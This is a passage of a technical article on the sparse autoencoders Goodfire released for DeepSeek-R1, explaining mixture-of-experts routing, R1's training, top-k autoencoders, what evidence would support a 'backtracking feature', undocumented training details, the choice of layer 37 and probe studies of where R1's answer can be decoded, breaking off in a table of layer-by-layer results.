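# Public sparse autoencoders for large mixture-of-experts reasoning models: what was released and what the evidence supports

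## Mixture-of-experts reasoning models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that people can recognise what each direction stands for. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internals how it produces its output. In April 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's announcement, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. Releases for smaller models of a similar design followed.

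People want such a release to provide "reasoning features", which are directions that become active, for example, when the model checks its work or switches approaches. Judging whether the evidence supports that description requires some knowledge of the model's design and training as well as of the autoencoder.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. In a transformer, the design behind DeepSeek-R1 and most other language models, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes an output and adds it back, so at any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all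 the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

In DeepSeek-R1 the vector has 7,168 numbers, and a single one of them, such as the 512th, probably has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so the individual coordinates aren't special. If the vector holds recognisable pieces of information, the place to look for them is in directions, which are particular mixtures of all 7,168 numbers.

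### Mixture-of-experts layers

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens' vectors, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters without using them all on every token.

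DeepSeek-R1 has the architecture of an earlier model from the same company, DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the layer. With u for the vector that arrives from the attention block and h for the vector that leaves, it comes to

$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

The output is the sum of the input, the output of one shared expert that processes every token, and a weighted sum of the outputs of the selected experts. S is the set of selected experts, eight in this model, and g_i is the weight on expert i.

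The router determines S and the weights. It stores one vector for each expert, takes the dot product of that vector with u, and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of their scores by the sum of the eight, so the weights add to 1.

Without balancing, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score that affects which experts are selected but not how they are weighted. Suppose three experts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the router picks two. Without corrections, it picks the first two, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the third expert has been underused and gets a correction of +0.4, its adjusted score of 0.7 exceeds 0.6, so the router picks it instead of the second. The weights still come from the original scores, so they are 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3/1.2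 = 0.25. For most of pretraining, DeepSeek adjusted each correction by 0.001 after every step, down for overloaded experts and up for underloaded ones.

Which experts are selected therefore depends partly on load balancing, so the selection should be read cautiously as a label for what the token is about. It still carries some information, since DeepSeek found in tests on a 16-billion-parameter model that experts specialised more by subject under this scheme than under the balancing penalty it replaced.

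The full model has 61 layers, the first three of which are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, for a total of 14,848 routed experts, and each token passes through 464 of them. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) numbers the layers from 0, so the expert layers are 3 to 60. This convention matters when a release identifies a layer by number.

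Klagges and colleagues also built a hybrid model by putting R1's routed experts into DeepSeek-V3-0324, a March 2025 update of V3 whose output has no separately marked reasoning trace. The hybrid kept V3-0324's own routers, attention blocks and shared experts. Averaged over a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a conversation benchmark (MT-Bench), it scored about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens. This suggests that much of what R1 gained from training is in the weights of its routed experts. The evidence is limited because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to train V3 in reasoning, so the parts kept from V3-0324 may also reflect some of that training.

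### How DeepSeek-R1 came to write reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. R1 encloses its trace in a pair of special markers. Traces can be long. The mathematics examples in one of R1's training sets averaged about 6,100 tokens, counting both trace and answer.

DeepSeek describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base checkpoint, which is the set of weights after pretraining (on 14.8 trillion tokens) and before any training to follow instructions or to reason at length. However, DeepSeek says the pretraining text included a good deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a significant amount of reasoning text.

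From this checkpoint DeepSeek first made an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model received a question with an instruction to reason first and answer second, and produced 16 attempts. Fixed rules gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the markers. The method then compared the attempts with one another:

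$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt, or away from it if A_i is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 reach the right answer. The format reward is then the same for every attempt and doesn't affect the advantages. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. No reward depended on the quality of the reasoning between the markers. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

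The model's wording also changed during training. DeepSeek asked three people for a list of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model acquiring new forms of reflection at particular stages. That may well be right, but the evidence is a count of words, which can also rise when responses get longer.

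R1's training had more stages than R1-Zero's, and these matter to anyone who wants to read R1's traces as a record of its computation. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek collected correct ones, had human annotators rewrite traces in a conversational first-person style, and used a language model to rewrite more the same way. It fine-tuned the base checkpoint on the result, then ran reinforcement learning again with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it fine-tuned on about 600,000 correct, readable answers sampled from the resulting model, together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

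Some of the phrases that make an R1 trace look like a person thinking appear because people at DeepSeek preferred that style and trained for it. For example, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek warns that the vivid patterns in the traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

DeepSeek also used these roughly 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller existing models. The resulting distilled models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitate R1's outputs but have no routed experts and none of R1's weights. Their names make it easy to mistake an experiment on a distilled model for one on R1.

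### The top-k sparse autoencoder

Researchers first tried to interpret language models one neuron at a time, but found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes limited interference as long as only a few of the things are present at once. A sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity to try to recover the directions.

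The top-k version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, is the easiest to follow. Call the activation x. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and multiplies by a matrix, which gives one score for every feature. It then keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right)$$

The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its feature's direction, adds up the results and puts the offset back:

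$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a very large number of activations.

This example applies the procedure to an activation of three numbers, x = (3.8, 3.4, 2), with five features and k = 2. To simplify the arithmetic, the offset is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues begin training. Each score is then the dot product of x with the feature's direction.

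| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.8 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 3.4 = 1.0 | no |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 2 = −0.44 | no |
| 5 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.8 | no |

The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The true activation was (3.8, 3.4, 2), so the error is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the squared error is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The error is feature 3 at strength 1, which was dropped because only two features could be kept. With k = 3 the reconstruction would have been perfect. Autoencoders for real models also leave some error, and anyone who looks only at the active features misses whatever that error contains.

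This toy autoencoder has a width of 5 and an expansion factor of 5/3, about 1.7. Real ones are far wider. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In the toy example, exactly two features are active on every token, so k and L0, the average number of active features, are both 2. Older designs have no k and instead penalize the total size of the scores, which makes L0 hard to set in advance and pushes every score towards zero.

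The training loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1, which could assign a separate direction to every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. Low reconstruction error is useful, but it cannot show that a given feature represents something a person would recognise. Some features represent nothing because they stop activating during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures, and 7% of the 16 million features did with them.

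### From activating text to a label

Training gives each feature a number and a direction, but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, record how active the feature is on each token, and collect the passages where it was most active, called its maximally activating examples. A person or another language model then reads these examples and writes a label describing what they have in common. The download page, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, supplies databases of such examples for every feature because most independent researchers cannot run a model as large as R1. The examples are nearly the only evidence those researchers can inspect.

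This evidence can make an overly broad explanation look accurate, a problem Gao and colleagues discuss as an "illusion" of interpretability. They cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation saying that it is active on every "stop" still gets a high score on a common automatic test. If a text has 1,000 instances of "stop", 100 of them after "don't" or "can't", the broad explanation covers all 100 tokens on which the feature is active, so its recall is 100%. But it wrongly predicts activity on the other 900, so its precision is 10%. A reader with a list of top examples sees only tokens where the feature was active, and so can judge recall but hardly precision. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

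They tried a simple remedy. They took a passage on which the feature was active and cut it down to the shortest ending that still produced at least half the original activation. Then they replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with padding to find out which ones mattered. The tokens that mattered form a pattern that can be tested for recall and precision on new text. This method works for features that respond to phrases, but it would reveal little about a feature that depended on the logic of a page-long argument, which is the kind people hope to find in a reasoning model.

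The choice of text also limits the method. If every passage in the database comes from a reasoning trace, the top examples of every feature will be passages of reasoning, even those of a feature that detects commas.

### Four claims about a "backtracking feature"

Backtracking is when a model abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier step. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a well-known example in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero, partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started to re-evaluate the problem step by step. If a feature's top examples all look like this, calling it a backtracking feature could mean any of four things.

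It could be a *pattern claim*, that the feature is active on passages where the model backtracks. The top examples support this but are not enough on their own. One should also check a random sample of the feature's activations, including weak ones, and count how many independently collected backtracking passages do not activate the feature. None of this requires changing the model.

A *specificity claim* is the stronger claim that the feature tracks backtracking itself, not the words that usually come with it. Top examples are nearly useless for testing this, since backtracking and those words occur together in R1's traces. More useful tests separate the two. They check whether the feature responds to "wait" in a sentence about a bus stop, whether it is active when a trace redoes a calculation without any of the usual words, and how it responds when "Wait, let me check" is inserted into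 a recipe. DeepSeek's rewriting of the training traces makes such tests more important, because a feature for R1's conversational style would also be active in most backtracking passages.

The *influence claim* is that adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes (steering) makes the model backtrack more, and subtracting it makes the model backtrack less. The experiment needs a comparison with other directions of the same size, since adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb the output somehow. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) makes an influence claim of this kind. It selects candidate features with an automatic metric, ReasonScore, and reports that amplifying them induces reasoning behaviour, which it calls causal evidence.

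The steering evidence is causal, but it does not establish whether the feature is specific to backtracking. Steering with a feature that only raises the probability of "Wait" could also produce real backtracking, because once the model writes "Wait", it is most likely to take a second look at the problem.

A direction's influence also depends on the model being steered. Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a steering vector for backtracking from a base model's activations, without using an autoencoder. Adding the vector made the reasoning model built on that base backtrack, but it did not make the base model do so. The direction was present in both models, so its presence alone is little evidence of how a model uses it. This result seems to conflict with the report in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that reasoning features exist only after reasoning fine-tuning, though the two may be compatible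 because a steering vector and an autoencoder feature are different objects.

The remaining claim, the *computation claim*, is that the model uses the feature to reach its answers. Most readers will take "backtracking feature" to mean this, and it is the hardest claim to support. Steering shows how the model can respond when the direction is added, but the computation claim is about ordinary runs, where nothing is added. Testing it would involve finding problems where the model makes a mistake, the feature becomes active and the model recovers, then deleting the feature at that moment and checking whether the mistake remains in the final answer. If the claim is true, deleting other features of similar strength should do less damage. A full test would also identify what activates the feature earlier in the network and whether that is related to the mistake. A deletion that changes nothing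 would not refute the claim, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error may carry the same information.

Gao and colleagues delete single features to see how many of the model's next-token scores each deletion changes. This is a useful measure of how concentrated a feature's effects are, but it doesn't test whether the model still solves the equation. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the model has many later chances to catch the same mistake.

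## The two sparse autoencoders released for DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire released the autoencoders on Hugging Face around 16 April 2025, according to the site's activity log for Daniel Balsam, who co-wrote the announcement. One covers general reasoning, and the other, which Goodfire documents much better, covers mathematics.

### What a download contains

The "l37" in the repository's name, DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37, stands for layer 37, the source of the activations. Goodfire's model card, the page that describes the files, includes a few lines of Python that download one weights file from the repository's math folder and load it with a function from a separate demonstration repository on GitHub. The card has no matching code for the general autoencoder.

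The snippet loads the autoencoder onto a CPU, with no graphics card. But finding which features are active on a new sentence also requires running the sentence through R1 and recording the activations at layer 37. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), which describes a project to rebuild R1's training pipeline, reports that the project's engineers ran the model on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

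Using the databases of maximally activating examples doesn't require such machines. They are in SQL format, so a user can query them for a single feature. Goodfire also published an interactive map of the general autoencoder's features, made with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep similar items close together. The announcement presents five features from the same autoencoder, described as "curated". Because Goodfire picked these by hand from more than 24,000, they can show that such features exist but not how common they are.

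The repository has an MIT licence. Anyone may use, change or sell the autoencoders as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice.

### The math autoencoder in numbers

The math folder has a 53-byte configuration file in which Goodfire lists three numbers: an input length of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4 and a k of 128. The autoencoder's size follows from them:

$$\text{width} = 4 \times 7{,}168 = 28{,}672$$

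$$\text{weights} = 2 \times 28{,}672 \times 7{,}168 = 411{,}041{,}792$$

The factor of 2 counts the encoder and the decoder, which each have one weight for every pair of feature and input number. Offsets add a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of parameters, depending on the design. At four bytes per weight, the autoencoder takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. It has about 0.06% as many parameters as R1.

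On each token, the share of features that are active is

$$\frac{128}{28{,}672} = \frac{1}{224} \approx 0.45\%$$

This also gives a sense of how much activity is ordinary. One of R1's mathematics examples, at the average length of 6,100 tokens, has 6,100 × 128 = 780,800 feature activations, or about 27 per feature if they were spread evenly. The real distribution will be far from even, with some features active on most tokens and others on none. Still, a feature that is active two dozen times in an example of this length is not unusual.

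Because k is fixed, the autoencoder keeps 128 features for every token, whether it is a comma or part of the decisive step of a proof, even if 40 would be enough for the comma. Some of the weakest activations may therefore be filler, which is a reason to consider how strongly a feature is active, not just whether it is active.

Goodfire gives no such numbers for the general autoencoder in the announcement or on the card. The highest feature number among the five showcased examples is 24186. An expansion factor of 3 would allow only 21,504 features, so if the factor is a whole number, it must be at least 4, for a width of at least 28,672. A user can find the exact width by checking the shape of the matrices in the weights file. The value of k is harder to recover because it doesn't affect their shape. Anyone who quotes k = 128 for the general autoencoder without further evidence is assuming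 that Goodfire trained both autoencoders the same way.

### What the autoencoders trained on

Goodfire trained the general autoencoder on R1's activations from a "custom reasoning dataset", which it also published. A dataset on its Hugging Face page, r1-collect, matches this description. It has about 27,300 rows and was last updated on 15 April 2025. The announcement does not break the dataset down by subject, so it's hard to know how wide a range of reasoning it covers.

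The math autoencoder's data has a much clearer history. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on OpenR1-Math and cites the post in which Hugging Face introduced OpenR1-Math-220k. To build that dataset, Hugging Face gave R1 400,000 math problems and instructed it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. R1 usually made two attempts at each problem, each limited to 16,000 tokens. A program then compared the final answers with reference answers. Because the program sometimes failed to parse a correct answer, Hugging Face had a Llama model recheck some of the rejected problems, which recovered 28,000. The dataset kept about 220,000 problems for which R1 had at least one correct solution.

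The text is R1's own writing, which suits a study of how R1 reasons. However, the filter removed the problems that R1 never solved. It also tended to exclude very long attempts, since an attempt that hits the limit before boxing an answer can't pass the check. Some wrong attempts may remain beside right ones, but the math autoencoder was probably trained on less text in which R1 gets hopelessly lost than R1's ordinary use would contain. A feature such as backtracking will therefore tend to appear in problems that R1 solved, and a label based on this data could make it look more useful than it is.

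Hugging Face divides the dataset into a default part with 94,000 problems and an extension with 131,000, which includes easier school problems. Goodfire doesn't say which it used.

### Why "found only in reasoning" is hard to show

Training allocates features to whatever most reduces the reconstruction error on the training activations. If R1 has a direction for restaurant reviews and the data contains no restaurant reviews, leaving that direction out does not increase the error. The autoencoder can instead use its features for finer distinctions within reasoning traces, perhaps with separate features for several kinds of "wait". Goodfire's choice of data was sensible because Goodfire wanted the features that R1 uses on challenging problems, and few of those would have appeared in a general web corpus.

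Examples from reasoning traces alone can't show that a feature is specific to reasoning. Suppose R1 has a direction that represents second thoughts, and it is active on one token in 500 in reasoning traces and just as often in novels and emails. An autoencoder trained on traces could learn this direction, and examples from traces alone would make it look like a reasoning feature. In a sample with equal amounts of traces and other text, such as novels and emails, about half of its activations would be in the other text.

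One check is to run ordinary text through R1 and see whether the supposed reasoning features are active on it. This needs no new autoencoder, but it can only test features the existing autoencoder learned from reasoning data. The other check is to train another autoencoder on ordinary text at the same layer. Goodfire's two autoencoders can't serve as controls for each other because both were trained on reasoning data.

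OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, had already built this kind of control for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* release contains autoencoders trained on three mixtures of text. Going by the folder names, one mixture has 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text collection, another has 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math, and the third has 400 million tokens of each. Because the totals are equal, differences between the autoencoders are more likely to come from the kind of text than from the amount.

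Individual features from this release are on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features. For an autoencoder trained only on OpenR1-Math, it shows a feature labeled "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants". For one trained only on SlimPajama, at the same layer, it shows a feature labeled "references to reading and processing written content". Two features out of 65,536 are too few to show that the training data caused this difference. Neuronpedia also took the example passages for the first autoencoder from OpenR1-Math and those for the second from SlimPajama, so the labels could differ even if the features were identical. A proper comparison would run all three autoencoders on the same text.

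Goodfire reports a "strong feature distribution shift" between R1's prompt, reasoning trace and final answer, meaning that different features tend to be active in each. This is relevant evidence, but Goodfire gives no figures for it. The shift could also come from differences in style between the trace and the answer rather than from reasoning.

A stronger claim is that reasoning training created the feature, so that R1 has it and DeepSeek-V3-Base does not. Testing this would also require activations from V3-Base, and Goodfire released no autoencoder for that model.

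### The wrong file

Goodfire says in a note on the card that it first uploaded the wrong version of the "logic SAE" and uploaded the correct one on 17 April. The "logic SAE" is almost certainly the general autoencoder, since the only other one in the release is for math. The first upload was around 16 April, so the wrong file was available for a day or two.

Goodfire doesn't explain what was wrong with the old file. It might have come from an earlier point in training, a separate training run or another layer. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 15204 from a separate run would be unrelated to the one in the announcement. Anyone who steered R1 with the old file using the new file's labels would then be adding an unrelated direction. A file from earlier in the same run would do less harm, because most features would probably keep their numbers and shift somewhat in direction.

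Few early users could have noticed the error, because checking that a listed feature is active on a passage from the databases requires running R1, and most of them lacked the machines to do so. Users can fix the problem by downloading the file again and discarding results from any copy that predates 17 April. The published snippet doesn't specify a version, so it fetches the current file, but a manually saved copy doesn't update. A paper that uses the general autoencoder should state the download date or, better, the identifier of the exact version. The note doesn't mention the math autoencoder, so there is no reason to think the error affected it.

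### Was it first?

Other groups had already published autoencoders for distilled R1 models, so Goodfire's claim to be first on "a true reasoning model" holds only if those distilled models don't count as true reasoning models.

OpenMOSS's set is the easiest to date because Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* places it in February 2025. By March, qresearch's Hugging Face collection *SAEs* included autoencoders for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama models. By then, the non-profit research group EleutherAI had also published *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*, an autoencoder for the smallest distilled model. EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*, for the same model, probably dates from January. It contains transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

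| Release | Model | Training text | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMOSS | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | general text, R1 math traces, or half of each | February 2025 |
| qresearch | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations | March 2025 |
| EleutherAI | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | educational web pages | March 2025 |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning data | April 2025 |

Whether these count as autoencoders for reasoning models depends on the definition. The distilled models write long traces before they answer, and they perform well. Hugging Face cites a score of 55.5% on the AIME 2024 competition for the 7-billion-parameter version, above the larger QwQ-32B-Preview, although its own test of the same model gave 43.3%. If reasoning models are defined by this behavior, the distilled models qualify and Goodfire was not first.

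They did not learn to reason the way R1 did, however, since their training on R1's outputs involved no reinforcement learning. If a "true" reasoning model is one that learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, none of the earlier releases contradicts Goodfire's claim. That distinction is fair, since a model that imitates reasoning traces may work differently inside from the model that produced them. But Goodfire doesn't state the definition, and a reader who takes the claim at face value could easily miss that OpenMOSS had published autoencoders trained on R1's traces two months earlier.

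The claim to be first at R1's size is more straightforward. R1 has more than nine times as many parameters as the largest of the earlier distilled models and the larger model in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which each have 70 billion. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder for GPT-4, a model of undisclosed size, but this doesn't count against the claim because the autoencoder's weights are not public.

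Although R1 is a large model, its autoencoders are not especially large. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer activation vector than R1, with 8,192 numbers, and OpenMOSS's autoencoders for an 8-billion-parameter model have 32,768 features each, more than R1's math autoencoder. Goodfire's achievement was mostly in running R1 at scale and collecting its activations, for which it built its own inference engine. For research on mixture-of-experts models, it matters more that the distilled models are dense, so their autoencoders can't provide evidence about a residual stream that routed experts write to.

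### What Goodfire left undocumented

The announcement, the card and the math configuration file do not include the number of training tokens, the final training loss, the random seeds or any figures for reconstruction quality. They also omit the share of features that died during training and the length of text that R1 processed at a time.

Of these, the token count may matter most. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a later post on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models but that a model of Kimi's size needs billions. It collected activations on 3 billion tokens for a first pass. R1 is about two-thirds as large as Kimi. If every row of r1-collect holds one trace of 6,100 tokens, the dataset has about 167 million tokens, roughly an eighteenth of what Goodfire used for Kimi. With one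 trace of the same length per problem, OpenR1-Math would have 1.3 billion. These are rough guesses, since the rows may be longer or shorter and Goodfire may have gone through the data several times. But they suggest that the general autoencoder, the source of all the showcased features, may have been trained on much less distinct text than the math one.

Text length matters because a model's activations can reflect an earlier mistake only if that mistake is still in its context. OpenMOSS's autoencoder for math traces has a context size of 1,024 tokens in the configuration on Neuronpedia, which is a small part of a typical trace. If Goodfire also cut the traces into short pieces, R1 would often have processed a "Wait" without the step that prompted it, and its activations at that point might reflect the wording more than the error.

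Goodfire found tokens with unusually strong activations near the start of R1's traces. Training minimises squared error, so an activation ten times as large as usual, with the same relative error, adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Researchers therefore often rescale activations or leave these tokens out. It is also unclear whether Goodfire did either.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds can learn partly different features. With only one autoencoder per dataset, nobody can check whether a feature such as 15204 would reappear in a second run. Someone with enough hardware to run R1 could use the published weights to measure the reconstruction error and count the dead features, but they would have to ask Goodfire for the number of tokens and the seeds.

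## The choice of layer and what it leaves out

Goodfire doesn't explain why it chose layer 37 or compare it with another layer, either in the announcement, which mentions only "R1's activations", or on the model card. Layer 37 is also the only layer of R1 in Goodfire's list of public models, so users would have to train a new autoencoder to make the comparison themselves.

### A layer about 60% of the way through

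R1's layers are numbered 0 to 60, so layer 37 is about 61% of the way through the model. Goodfire had earlier used layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (59%) and layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (63%), also without giving a reason. The most likely explanation is that Goodfire reused a relative depth that had worked before.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* offers the closest thing to a rationale. It says that steering works better with autoencoders around the middle of a model, while classification probably benefits from early or late layers. Many of Goodfire's first experiments on R1 were about steering, so a layer slightly past the middle would make sense. But the remark concerns a dense model, and Goodfire published no layer-by-layer measurements to support it.

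The announcement, card and configuration file also do not specify which vector at layer 37 the autoencoders reconstruct. The math autoencoder's configuration gives an input length of 7,168, which fits the residual stream but also the output of an attention block or an expert layer. The residual stream is the best guess, because Goodfire used it for Llama 3 8B in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire's later post on Kimi K2 Thinking also describes autoencoders in general as reconstructing the residual stream.

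If the vector comes from the end of layer 37, another 23 layers follow, with 5,888 of R1's 14,848 routed experts. The autoencoder's input for a token excludes everything those layers add to the token's vector. Those additions don't directly reach layer 37 of later tokens either, because each layer's attention block reads earlier tokens' vectors at its own depth. A result computed in layer 45 is available to layers 46 to 60 of the next token, but it reaches layer 37 only if R1 writes a token that expresses it. An autoencoder at layer 37 could therefore miss a conclusion that remains in R1's later layers for hundreds of tokens.

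An autoencoder trained on a single layer can also miss part of a feature. When Goodfire steered Llama 3 8B, some features worked reliably while others that looked very similar had almost no effect. Goodfire conjectured that the model builds some features up over several layers, so an autoencoder on a middle layer captures only part of the direction, and later layers add the rest regardless of the steering. If R1 does this too, a weak steering result at layer 37 doesn't show that the feature is unimportant.

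### Where R1's answer can be decoded

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations, provide some evidence of which layers hold information about R1's conclusions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one probe for each layer of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1 than the one Goodfire used for the autoencoders. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Goodfire.

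The researchers gave R1 multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded its activations at every layer and token. The main question set was MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. They trained each probe to predict the option R1 would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct, from traces cut off at random points.

They used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines the tokens' activations using those weights. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which use a single token's activation. They also trained an attention probe on shuffled answers to check that the probe couldn't solve the task by itself. They averaged accuracy over all positions in each response, then over responses.

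| Probe | Test questions | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | MMLU-Redux | 32 | 87.98% |
| Linear, one token | MMLU-Redux | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention, random labels | MMLU-Redux | 25 | 28.24% |
| Attention, trained on MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond | 39 | 67.77% |

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually require several steps. The researchers put chance at 28%.

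Boppana and colleagues report in their appendix that attention probes can decode the answer from layers 20 to 60, with a sharp change at layer 20. In the main text they describe the range as the second half of the layers. Layer 37 is inside both ranges and lies between the best layers for MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The exact peaks deserve little weight, since the paper treats layer 52 as the best layer in some of its GPQA plots. On this evidence Goodfire's choice is reasonable, and a layer below 20 would probably have been worse.

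The probe results give it little support beyond that. An autoencoder processes one token at a time, as the linear probe does, and the linear probe barely beat chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it available at every token. A layer 37 feature that represents "the answer is B" and stays active throughout the trace is therefore unlikely. If there is a feature for the answer, it is probably active on a few tokens, and finding it would require knowing which ones.

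The probes also decode R1's answer, not how R1 reached it. On MMLU-Redux, they did well above chance while R1 was still processing the question, before it started its trace. R1 may often have recalled those answers without much reasoning. A layer from which a probe can decode "B" might contain nothing about how R1 checks a calculation, and a successful probe doesn't establish that R1 uses the information the probe decodes.

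Failed probes are hard to interpret too. When Boppana and colleagues trained probes with a learning rate 100 times lower than the one they chose, even the best layer scored about 25.5%, no better than guessing. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, probes failed at most layers, and they suspected unstable training. The sharp change at layer 20 in R1 looks real, but problems in training the probes could also explain some of the weak results in earlier layers.

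Boppana and colleagues also studied backtracking and similar changes of course, which are closer to what people want from reasoning features. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each step of R1's traces. It found 0.020 changes of course per step in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 in the others. R1 therefore seems to reconsider more when its answer is less settled. But when they checked whether individual changes of course happened close to shifts in the probe's prediction, the results differed between datasets and depended heavily on the size of the window used to judge closeness. They made the first comparison with the layer 60 probe and didn't repeat it across layers, so it doesn't show that backtracking is located at layer 37 or any other layer.

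### Layer by layer in a small distilled model

*Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders at different layers more directly, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues wanted to use autoencoders to make small models reason better. They trained an autoencoder on one layer of a source model, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning, and inserted it at the same layer of the distilled model itself, so that all later layers received the reconstruction.

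With the autoencoder frozen, they trained a small set of extra weights to make the model's predictions match those it made without the autoencoder. Finally they removed the autoencoder and tested the model on six mathematics and science benchmarks. They did this separately for layers 2 to 27 of the model's 28, with these average scores:

| Layer | Score (%) | Layer | Score (%) | Layer | Score (%) |
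|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.84 | 11 | 48.12 | 20 | 45.83 |
| 3 | 46.48 | 12 | 47.60 | 21 | 47.90 |
| 4 | 47.11 | 13 | 47.28 | 22 | 46.70 |
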